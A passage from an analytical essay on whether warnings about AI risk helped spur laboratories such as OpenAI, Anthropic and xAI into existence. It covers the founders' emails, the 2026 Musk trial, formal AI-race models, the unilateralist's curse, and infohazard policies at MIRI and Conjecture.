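The second step came from the warnings. Without that step, Google's lead would have been an ordinary business matter, like its lead in web search. The third and fourth steps came from rivalry with Google. The first step has a mixed origin. Vinge and Bostrom had both argued for it, but many people in the technology industry believe that nobody can stop a useful invention, so Altman may have reached it without their arguments.

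The fifth step is the weakest. Bostrom's warning that races make developers careless counts against it, because a new laboratory adds a competitor. The laboratory would reduce the danger only if it won or persuaded the others to take more care, and the founders had little evidence that it could do either. At a dinner in July 2015, Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, mainly discussed whether a new project could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive.

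In the June email, Altman proposed releasing the letter to the government only once the laboratory was under way, and there is no sign that the two men ever sent it. A few months earlier the warning had led them to ask for regulation, and now it was leading them to start an AI laboratory. Altman promised that the laboratory would support all regulation, but supporting rules proposed by others does less to bring about regulation than campaigning for it.

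Musk's later emails show how the fear of a rival can sustain itself. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and asked for a high sense of urgency. OpenAI (2024) published the message during the litigation. If every AI laboratory overestimates its competitors, each one speeds up in response, which makes the others' estimates of it more accurate. In July 2017, after reading about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He suggested that this might be another reason to change course, and Brockman replied with a plan to move from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project.

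### Many AIs instead of one

OpenAI's founders planned to reduce the danger by spreading the technology widely. They hoped this would prevent anyone from gaining the decisive lead that Bostrom had described. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview at the launch in which Altman said that a world with many AIs would be better able to stop occasional bad actors than one with "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else".

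Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected within a week of OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a cheap atomic device that usually blows up half the world when its builder makes a mistake. To stop any one country from monopolising it, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Sharing AI helps if the main danger is a bad owner, but if the main danger is a machine that nobody can control, sharing puts it in the hands of the least careful person who can afford the computers.

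The dispute depends largely on the speed of takeoff. Thousands of similar systems might keep one another in check if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff, the first system to start improving itself would leave the others behind within days, so owning a copy of the previous week's system would offer no protection.

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published email sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that as they got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open", and that it was fine not to share the science so long as everyone benefited from the results. Musk agreed. This is a small but clear case of a warning producing restraint, less than a month after OpenAI's launch. The restraint was also convenient for OpenAI, because secret methods are harder for competitors to copy.

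In November 2015, before the launch, Altman told Musk that, as a further safeguard, the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The rule would not have restricted building such technology. The first three people to enforce it would have been Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who all had a stake in the laboratory's success.

### What the trial of 2026 left open

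Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to get control of a planned for-profit company, and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported in January that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had allowed his claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to go to trial. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court never decided whether the founders had misled him. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) noted that an antitrust claim remained unresolved.

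The judge in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI had made it clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, but Musk's testimony touched on them. He said he had once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page thought that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark, and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit". Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports the exchange at length.

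If Musk was telling the truth, he objected to Google's lead partly because Page ignored the warning, so the warning and the rivalry are hard to separate. But Musk also distrusted DeepMind, whose founders hadn't ignored it. Shane Legg had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, and Hassabis himself had raised the danger with Musk. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. He then refused to give Musk control of OpenAI for the same reason. Sincere worry about AI evidently did little to make its builders trust one another.

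Musk's lawsuit also alleges that Altman only pretended to share Musk's fears to get his money and contacts, which OpenAI denies. Altman's sincerity matters less to whether warnings encourage pursuit of the technology than it did to the lawsuit, because the warning influenced Musk either way, and Altman either acted on it himself or used it to raise funds.

### Altman's tribute and Yudkowsky's verdict

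On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman's statement is weak evidence that the warnings backfired, though people often cite it as a confession. He wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, when Yudkowsky was telling the public that companies like Altman's would kill everyone. Calling Yudkowsky the great accelerator of AGI embarrasses him and makes OpenAI look like the natural outcome of his ideas. It is also hard to believe that he did "more than anyone else" to accelerate AGI, given the work of Hinton and the engineers who made the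 chips. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeated that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to found OpenAI, but it added no independent support because its source was Altman.

The documents from 2015 give the remark only indirect support. Altman recommended a book by Bostrom, who had drawn on Yudkowsky's work, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of his posts. The email that proposed the laboratory mentions Google but not Yudkowsky. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes another route, in which Yudkowsky influenced Thiel, and Thiel talked with Altman about DeepMind's progress. If so, Altman would have heard about both the danger of AI and the competitor, DeepMind, from Thiel.

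Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI's founding was enormously important, but he thinks it was a disaster. He has written that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that anything else its founders did with their lives is negligible by comparison. He says people in the field had begun to cooperate, and that Musk ruined this by making the question about who should own AI.

Yudkowsky isn't a neutral judge either. He had spent years trying to prevent such a race, and he blames those who misused the warning rather than those who gave it. The cooperation he remembers was also limited to one friendly conference and a non-binding open letter, while Google was hiring as many of the leading researchers as it could. Still, the letter on regulation that Altman and Musk set aside suggests that there was some cooperation to lose.

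### Four questions about OpenAI

The warning reached OpenAI's founders before they started the laboratory, and the evidence for this is better than it was for DeepMind. Musk recommended Bostrom's book sixteen months before the launch, and Altman recommended it three months before he proposed the laboratory. But Altman was interested in AI before he published his fears about it. In February 2014, before the book appeared, he blogged that AI was the technology trend people were most likely to be ignoring. He later told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If he remembers the date correctly, the warning gave him an argument for something he already wanted to do.

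It is harder to say whether the founders would have built a laboratory without the warning. They didn't need it to get the idea, because DeepMind had already shown that a start-up could pursue AGI and sell for hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman would probably have backed some AI project through Y Combinator. But Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, and he probably would not have given that to a non-profit with no product if he had thought AI harmless. His money and fame also helped with hiring. According to an early draft of the launch announcement, the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Altman raised salaries because DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, but OpenAI's promise to do the right thing with a dangerous technology still let it hire people whom richer companies wanted, and it could not have made that promise without the warning.

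The warnings therefore probably contributed more to OpenAI's founding than to DeepMind's. Without Musk, OpenAI might have started later, as a small research group attached to Y Combinator, and might never have recruited Sutskever from Google.

OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models in 2018, and it says that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and set off a race among the largest technology companies. Google would eventually have released a similar product without OpenAI. Its researchers had invented the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it was reluctant to release. A fair guess is that without OpenAI the commercial race would have begun one to three years later. That delay would have been valuable if people had used it to prepare, but much less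 so if Google had used it to extend its lead in private.

The same warnings also led to some caution, but on balance they seem to have done more to create OpenAI than to restrain it. Musk's $10 million for safety research was the largest gift the subject had received, though he gave almost four times as much to OpenAI. The company did safety research from early on, and in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. Such promises would remove much of the danger of a race if laboratories kept them. But the same charter says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and it has never stopped competing with a rival and helped it instead.

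### Anthropic and xAI

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Amodei had read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts and attended the dinner that led to OpenAI, so he had known the earlier argument from the start. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind because of Yudkowsky's writing, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

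Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023. It expected very powerful AI soon, thought that nobody yet knew how to make it safe, and argued that much of the necessary research can be done only on the most capable models, so a safety laboratory has to build them or have access to them. Anthropic has also said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the front. OpenAI's founders reasoned the same way about Google in 2015 as Anthropic later did about OpenAI.

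The claim about research is new, and it is a stronger argument than any in the 2015 emails. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems to study it. But a founder could also seek that access by staying at OpenAI or by working for an outside institute with an agreement to test its models. The claim justifies starting a new competitor only if those alternatives fail.

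The counterfactual also differs, because Anthropic's founders were already building some of the world's most capable models, and most of them would presumably have continued. The warning led them to move from one company to another. Still, founding Anthropic added a competitor to the field, and the company's later pitch to investors brought in much more money. Anthropic says that it had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. ChatGPT came out a few months later and the race began anyway, which shows how little one company can achieve by delaying when a rival doesn't do the same.

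Musk repeated the pattern more clearly. In March 2023 he signed a public call to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. OpenAI told the court that he signed only days after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, and accused him of wanting an advantage for it. He may equally have sincerely supported the pause and still wanted a laboratory in case the call failed, as it did. At the trial in 2026 Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the control of anyone hoping to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, as Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

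## 2013 to 2023: who acts on a warning, in argument and in formal models

Many people read *Superintelligence*, and two of them later helped start OpenAI. By the early 2020s, some people who worried about AI feared that warnings generally move the few who can build the technology more easily than the many who would have to restrain it. Over the same years, philosophers, economists and political scientists were writing mathematical models of races to build a dangerous technology. They were asking a slightly different question, so their models don't settle whether warnings backfire. But we can use the models to work out what a warning would have to change to make a race more dangerous.

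### The asymmetric-audience argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how a warning can go wrong in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes. To make a friend worry about AI, you have to convince him that it could become extremely powerful in his lifetime and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. He won't care about the danger until he believes in the power, so you start with the power, which is also easier to understand. He accepts that part, misses the rest, and tries to make sure that people or countries he likes build it first.

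Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so nobody can check them. He worried most about national security officials. He thought governments were obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers to the whole world.

His story is one version of the asymmetric-audience argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

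1. Only a few people can build or fund advanced AI, and they gain money, power and prestige by doing so.
2. Restraint works only if many people agree to it, and most of them gain little by taking part.
3. A warning that AI is dangerous also tells both groups that AI is powerful, and the power is easier to grasp than the danger.
4. Therefore a warning will usually cause more building than restraint.

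The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. The first two premises describe how easily each group acts once something has prompted it. They don't establish whether the warning prompts the builders, who may have had the same idea for years.

Builders often know what AI might do without an outside warning. Demis Hassabis is probably one example, and specialists hear about progress from colleagues, rivals and their own experiments. A warning would add even less once developers publicly announced the same goal. If the people who see a danger keep quiet, builders still know most of what they need. Legislators and voters have none of these sources, and they can't restrain something nobody has told them about. Karnofsky also thought raising awareness was better than silence. He expected that if nobody had tried it, almost no one would be working on the major risks from AI. Such a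 world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thought it would be worse on balance.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a small group can sometimes stop a technology. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid them and Grace thinks both could make a country more competitive. She also lists ways to slow AI without the whole world's consent, such as persuading funders, limiting the supply of computing power, or getting laboratories to agree in advance when they would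 pause. She also suggests telling the public, and expects broad disapproval to affect many separate decisions about jobs, company policies and laws.

These examples show that restraint is common, but they make restraint of AI look more likely than it was. The Food and Drug Administration already had the legal power to stop a trial, while in 2022 no American agency had comparable power over the training of an AI model. Many people would have had to agree to create that power first. The second premise therefore describes AI in the early 2020s fairly well, even though it is false of technology in general.

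Better wording might weaken the third premise. Karnofsky wanted people to stress that AI could turn on those who build it, since this gives a reader less reason to try to build it first. He titled his essay series "most important century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to excite the wrong readers less, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. This advice is sensible, but its effect is limited. *Superintelligence* contained the same warning, and Musk and Altman still started a laboratory.

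### Ten builders and a thousand cautious readers

An example with invented numbers helps separate the points in dispute. Suppose a warning reaches ten companies that can build advanced AI and a thousand cautious readers who can't. Two of the companies (20%) start only because of the warning, and each adds 5 units of risk, for a total of 10. Ten of the cautious readers (1%) act, perhaps by doing safety research or campaigning for a law, and each removes 0.5 units, for a total of 5. The net effect of the warning is to raise the risk by 5 units.

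Now suppose nearly all the builders already had the idea, so the warning draws in only 1% of them, or a tenth of a company on average. This adds 0.5 units. The cautious readers still remove 5, so the warning does more good than harm.

But companies that are already building may read the warning as a reason to hurry. Suppose each of them was adding 5 units of risk and now raises its effort by a tenth. If risk rises in proportion to effort, together they add about 5 more units, which makes the warning harmful again, though only slightly.

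| Invented case | Added by new builders | Added by extra effort | Removed by cautious readers | Net change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of builders newly drawn in | 10 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 1% newly drawn in | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 1% newly drawn in, the rest work a tenth harder | 0.5 | about 5 | 5 | about +0.5 |

Whether the builders already knew is therefore a separate question from whether they tried harder, just as idea hazards and attention hazards require separate evidence. In the example's second case, a rise of about 9% in the existing builders' effort is enough to cancel all the warning's benefit, and a rise that small would be hard to detect in a company that was growing quickly anyway.

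The result is just as sensitive to the share of cautious readers who act. If 2% of them act instead of 1%, they remove 10 units, and the warning is beneficial or neutral in all three cases. Averages also hide the few people who matter most. A reader who writes a law that passes might remove far more than the average 0.5 units, and a reader with a billion dollars might add far more than the average 5.

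### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three researchers at or close to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how builders behave once a race has started. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), they assume that the first team to build AI wins and that every team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their most surprising result is that the race often becomes more dangerous when the teams know more.

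Each of the model's *n* teams has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everybody. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by choosing less safety.

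A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At zero enmity a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

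In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when μ is at least *en*.

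If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. The danger is then that a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the teams are weak.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, because the rival could draw level only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. If the lead is 0.1, the leader can choose no more than 0.1, and a disaster is 90% likely. For any enmity, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

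For two teams with an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the bottom row, two randomly chosen teams are quite likely to be close to each other but much less likely to both be weak, which is why knowing the rival's position does so much damage there. The paper calls this effect a special case of an information hazard.

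When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in some races and keeping it secret in others, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

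### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep the trade-off between speed and safety, but limit the race to two states and give the state with the lower score some chance of winning by luck.

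The leader's chance of winning depends on how far its score is ahead, *d*, and on a number called decisiveness, *m*. The chance is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and more than 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's win becomes certain and the model approaches the earlier one with two teams.

Learning a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. If a state learns that the two are far apart, cutting corners is pointless and both can relax, but if it learns that they are close, it may start cutting corners to get ahead. In a very decisive race the second effect is stronger, at least when enmity is high, so public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, giving up safety only slightly improves the chance of winning, so even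 close rivals are reluctant to do it, and public information is safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, and the safer kind of information changes at an *m* of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Their correction applies only to what states know about their rivals. In their model, as in the earlier one, a race in which states don't even know their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which they do.

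Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. That may be true of the first 40 missiles, but the United States built nearly all of the more than 1,000 it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead. They contrast this race with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched that same October, which publicly and truthfully demonstrated a narrow lead. The United States responded by speeding up its own programme and launched a satellite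 four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both cases to explain the model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that transparency isn't a simple remedy, since it can help or hurt a slowdown.

### Where a warning would enter these models

In both models, the information is about how capable the racers are, such as "The other laboratory is three months behind." The warning "AI could automate AI research and cause an intelligence explosion" is mostly about what the technology could do. The models leave this kind of information out because they assume every team already knows what the prize is worth, how bad a disaster would be and that a race is on. *Racing to the precipice* therefore does not prove that warnings about AI make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and his co-authors say they treat entry into the race as fixed, and they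 suggest a later model in which a state could decide to stay out.

The models can still represent a warning as a change in one of the quantities they hold fixed. A warning could bring in more teams, make the prize look larger, or make everybody more afraid of a disaster. The first two changes usually raise the risk, and the third lowers it.

A larger prize raises the chance of disaster by increasing enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states hate each other or because losing would be very bad for them. Teams have little reason to cut corners to win a race for a slightly better tank. But suppose two teams start with an enmity of 0.5, and a warning persuades both that the winner will be able to dominate the world. Each now thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, so enmity rises to 1. If μ is 2 and both teams' capabilities are public, the chance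 of disaster rises from 23% to 42% under the 2013 paper's formula.

Fear of a disaster pulls the other way, because enmity depends on how bad losing looks in comparison with a disaster. Suppose the same warning also convinces both teams that a disaster would be as much worse than losing as losing is worse than winning. Enmity then falls back to 0.5, and the risk falls back to 23%. The next table uses the same formula to combine this change with new entrants:

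| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 32% |
| 4 | 61% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |

With two hostile teams, the model gives a 42% risk. If a warning halves their enmity but brings in a third team that is equally afraid, the risk falls to 32%. If it brings in three new teams instead, the risk rises to 45%, because the reduced enmity doesn't offset the effect of the added teams. These percentages don't estimate real-world risk, since nobody knows the right values of μ or *e*. But the comparison shows why two people can agree that a warning frightened the builders and still disagree about whether it helped.

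Some new entrants add more risk than others. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard in a moderately hostile race doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A warning may therefore do little harm if it draws in a weak state, but a lot if it draws in a founder who can hire the best researchers. In the 2013 model, adding teams can even lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

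The fear also has to be shared. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average harm from a disaster rises. But they also find that a state that fears a disaster will cut more corners on safety against a rival that fears it less. Frightening only the most careful competitor therefore reduces the danger less than one might expect. Shared fear has a larger role in a more recent model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms can race or limit their speed to match progress in safety. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. As the risk rises, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high enough, only restraint is. If firms respond to the risk as they perceive it, a convincing warning could move them from racing to restraint, although a mild one might change nothing.

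Warnings about an intelligence explosion have two further effects that warnings about other dangers of AI lack. The first is on how decisive states expect the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress are also likely to believe that a small lead will matter a great deal, and Bostrom argues that a short lead matters more in a fast takeoff. In most versions of these models, a more decisive race is more dangerous, so people who believe in a fast takeoff have more reason to cut corners on safety, even if they turn out to be wrong.

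The second effect is on what builders know about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to their safest case, because teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. A warning that identifies automated AI research as the route removes some of that ignorance, and a company with many good programmers and a lot of computing power learns that it is well placed. In the example with two teams and μ of 2, moving from complete ignorance to knowledge of one's own capability raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33%. This is the closest the formal models come to supporting the claim that warnings backfire, and it rests on the part of the 2013 result that Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed. It applies only to warnings specific enough to tell a builder something about how to proceed, not to general statements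 that AI may be dangerous.

### The most optimistic reader

The models treat all the teams as equally afraid or equally hostile, but real readers of a warning differ. Even if most of those who could afford to build the technology decided against it, the warning could still create a new competitor if one of them disagreed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is likely even if everybody means well.

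In one model, several people can each do something that would affect everyone, such as releasing a genetically altered mosquito. Each wants to do it only if it would be good for the world. They estimate its value separately, with errors as likely to be too low as too high, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. Since one person is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of people.

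In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1, so nobody should take it, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person will wrongly think the action is a good idea about 16% of the time. With *N* people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, which is about 50% for four people and more than 80% for ten.

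Suppose that starting another AI laboratory in 2015 was a bad idea, and that ten people with enough money and talent considered it after reading about the danger. Nine might have decided that a new competitor would make the race worse. The tenth, who was surest that he could build AI safely and win the race, would have started a company. The people who start such laboratories will tend to be those who most overestimate their own chances, even if they are sincerely concerned for humanity. Ambition and money, which the model leaves out, would raise the highest estimate further.

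Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which everyone has to cooperate and any one person can spoil the result. A pause in AI development fits this case if it works only when every leading developer joins. Even if the pause is a good idea, the developer with the lowest opinion of it may refuse, and a refusal becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. This is the best support for the asymmetric-audience argument, because it explains how one developer's judgement can be enough to start building or to make restraint fail. The explanation doesn't assume that builders are greedier or cleverer than other people.

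The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of their historical examples. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors write that he triggered the British project on his own. That gives him too much credit, since Frisch and Peierls reached their conclusions separately. But he fits the pattern in another way, because he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

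A careful person can correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if she were the only one in favour, and acting only if the idea still looks good. In one version of the model, where the true value is uncertain, each person in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that the curse applies to people who ignore their own fallibility, not to everyone who can act alone. This is right, but company founders seldom lower their estimate of an idea because nobody else has tried it, and investors pay them for raising it.

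Groups can correct for it too. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which set guidelines for resuming the work. The people who received the warning were the builders, and they held back without being forced to by the public or a government. This case is hard to reconcile with the asymmetric-audience argument. It helped that the scientists could identify one another and were giving up only months of research, whereas an AI company that paused might have lost its investors.

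The curse is also weaker for AI laboratories than in the simple model. Altman needed Musk's money and researchers such as Sutskever to found OpenAI. Any of these people could have refused, so several had to be optimistic at once. Readers of the same few books also tend to make the same mistakes, and ten people who share an error are less likely to include one extreme optimist than ten who err independently. But founders choose whom to ask, and they will look for people who already agree with them.

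Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone most contemporaries thought was wrong, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against their argument. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse could be real even if it has usefully offset an excess of deference. History is also a poor guide to actions that could cause human extinction, since nobody would be left to record the failures.

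The same reasoning applies to the decision to issue a warning. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how and published it. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Similarly, if ten researchers know something alarming about AI and nine think it safer to keep quiet, the tenth can still publish it.

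## 2016 to 2025: from withholding to publishing among AI safety researchers

People who fear AI can refuse to publish technical results that would make AI systems more capable, such as a cheaper way to train them. This guards against data and idea hazards, because outsiders can't use a result they never see. They can also avoid telling the public that AI may soon speed up its own development. Good published that idea in 1965, so keeping quiet about it now guards mainly against an attention hazard.

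Between 2016 and 2025, AI safety researchers tried both withholding and publishing. They wrote formal rules for technical results, but relied mostly on informal custom to keep quiet about AI speeding up its own development. By 2025, some of them were publishing long papers on the intelligence explosion and seeking readers in government.

### Secret research at MIRI and Conjecture

In 2013 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls such research "nondisclosed-by-default".

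MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful machine at a goal. Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing them. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It shows how large the errors can be but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it helps only people who want reliable answers. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but machine learning grew out of it. MIRI couldn't tell which kind of result it would find, and an insight's consequences might take five or ten years to appear, so it preferred long delays before publishing.

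Soares gave other reasons for secrecy too. He said that MIRI's researchers were avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and that they thought more freely in private. He also said that explaining half-formed work to outsiders took time, and that most machine-learning researchers had no use for such work yet. But he expected secrecy to make it harder to hire people, attract donors and get useful criticism, and he called these drawbacks substantial.

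In the same document, Soares wrote that AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and that the recent speed of progress alarmed many of his colleagues. MIRI therefore made its warning public while keeping its methods secret. It had put less effort into persuading people because it thought many others were already doing so and its own staff were better at research.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, wrote stricter rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* sorted projects into secret, private and public, and any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable had to start as secret. Employees who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their jobs. The policy also calculated the chance that a group would keep its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. Conjecture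 therefore required a written list of the people who knew each secret.

Most of Conjecture's policy covered new code, techniques and theories, but it also required staff to hide the company's use of, or even interest in, a published technique for training networks faster. This is an unusually clear written rule against an attention hazard. Anyone could already read about the technique, but Conjecture feared that its own interest would draw more attention to it.

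Yet Conjecture published the policy on LessWrong, along with its belief that AGI was not many years away and that existing companies were racing towards it. If the danger was attracting attention, it was strange to guard technical details more closely than these beliefs. A technical reader might learn something from Conjecture's training method, but an investor would care far more about the claim that AGI was close.

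### Cotra's draft and the reluctance to discuss dates

No organisation seems to have published a rule against discussing acceleration, so the evidence that researchers kept quiet about it comes mainly from recollections and forum comments. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher recalled that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They feared that serious discussion of the date within their circle would make AI arrive sooner.

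When another forum member asked whether anybody still believed this, one person defended the fear. He thought that talk of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, and that this research had then encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. Scaling laws let researchers predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. He still thought that public discussion did more good than harm.

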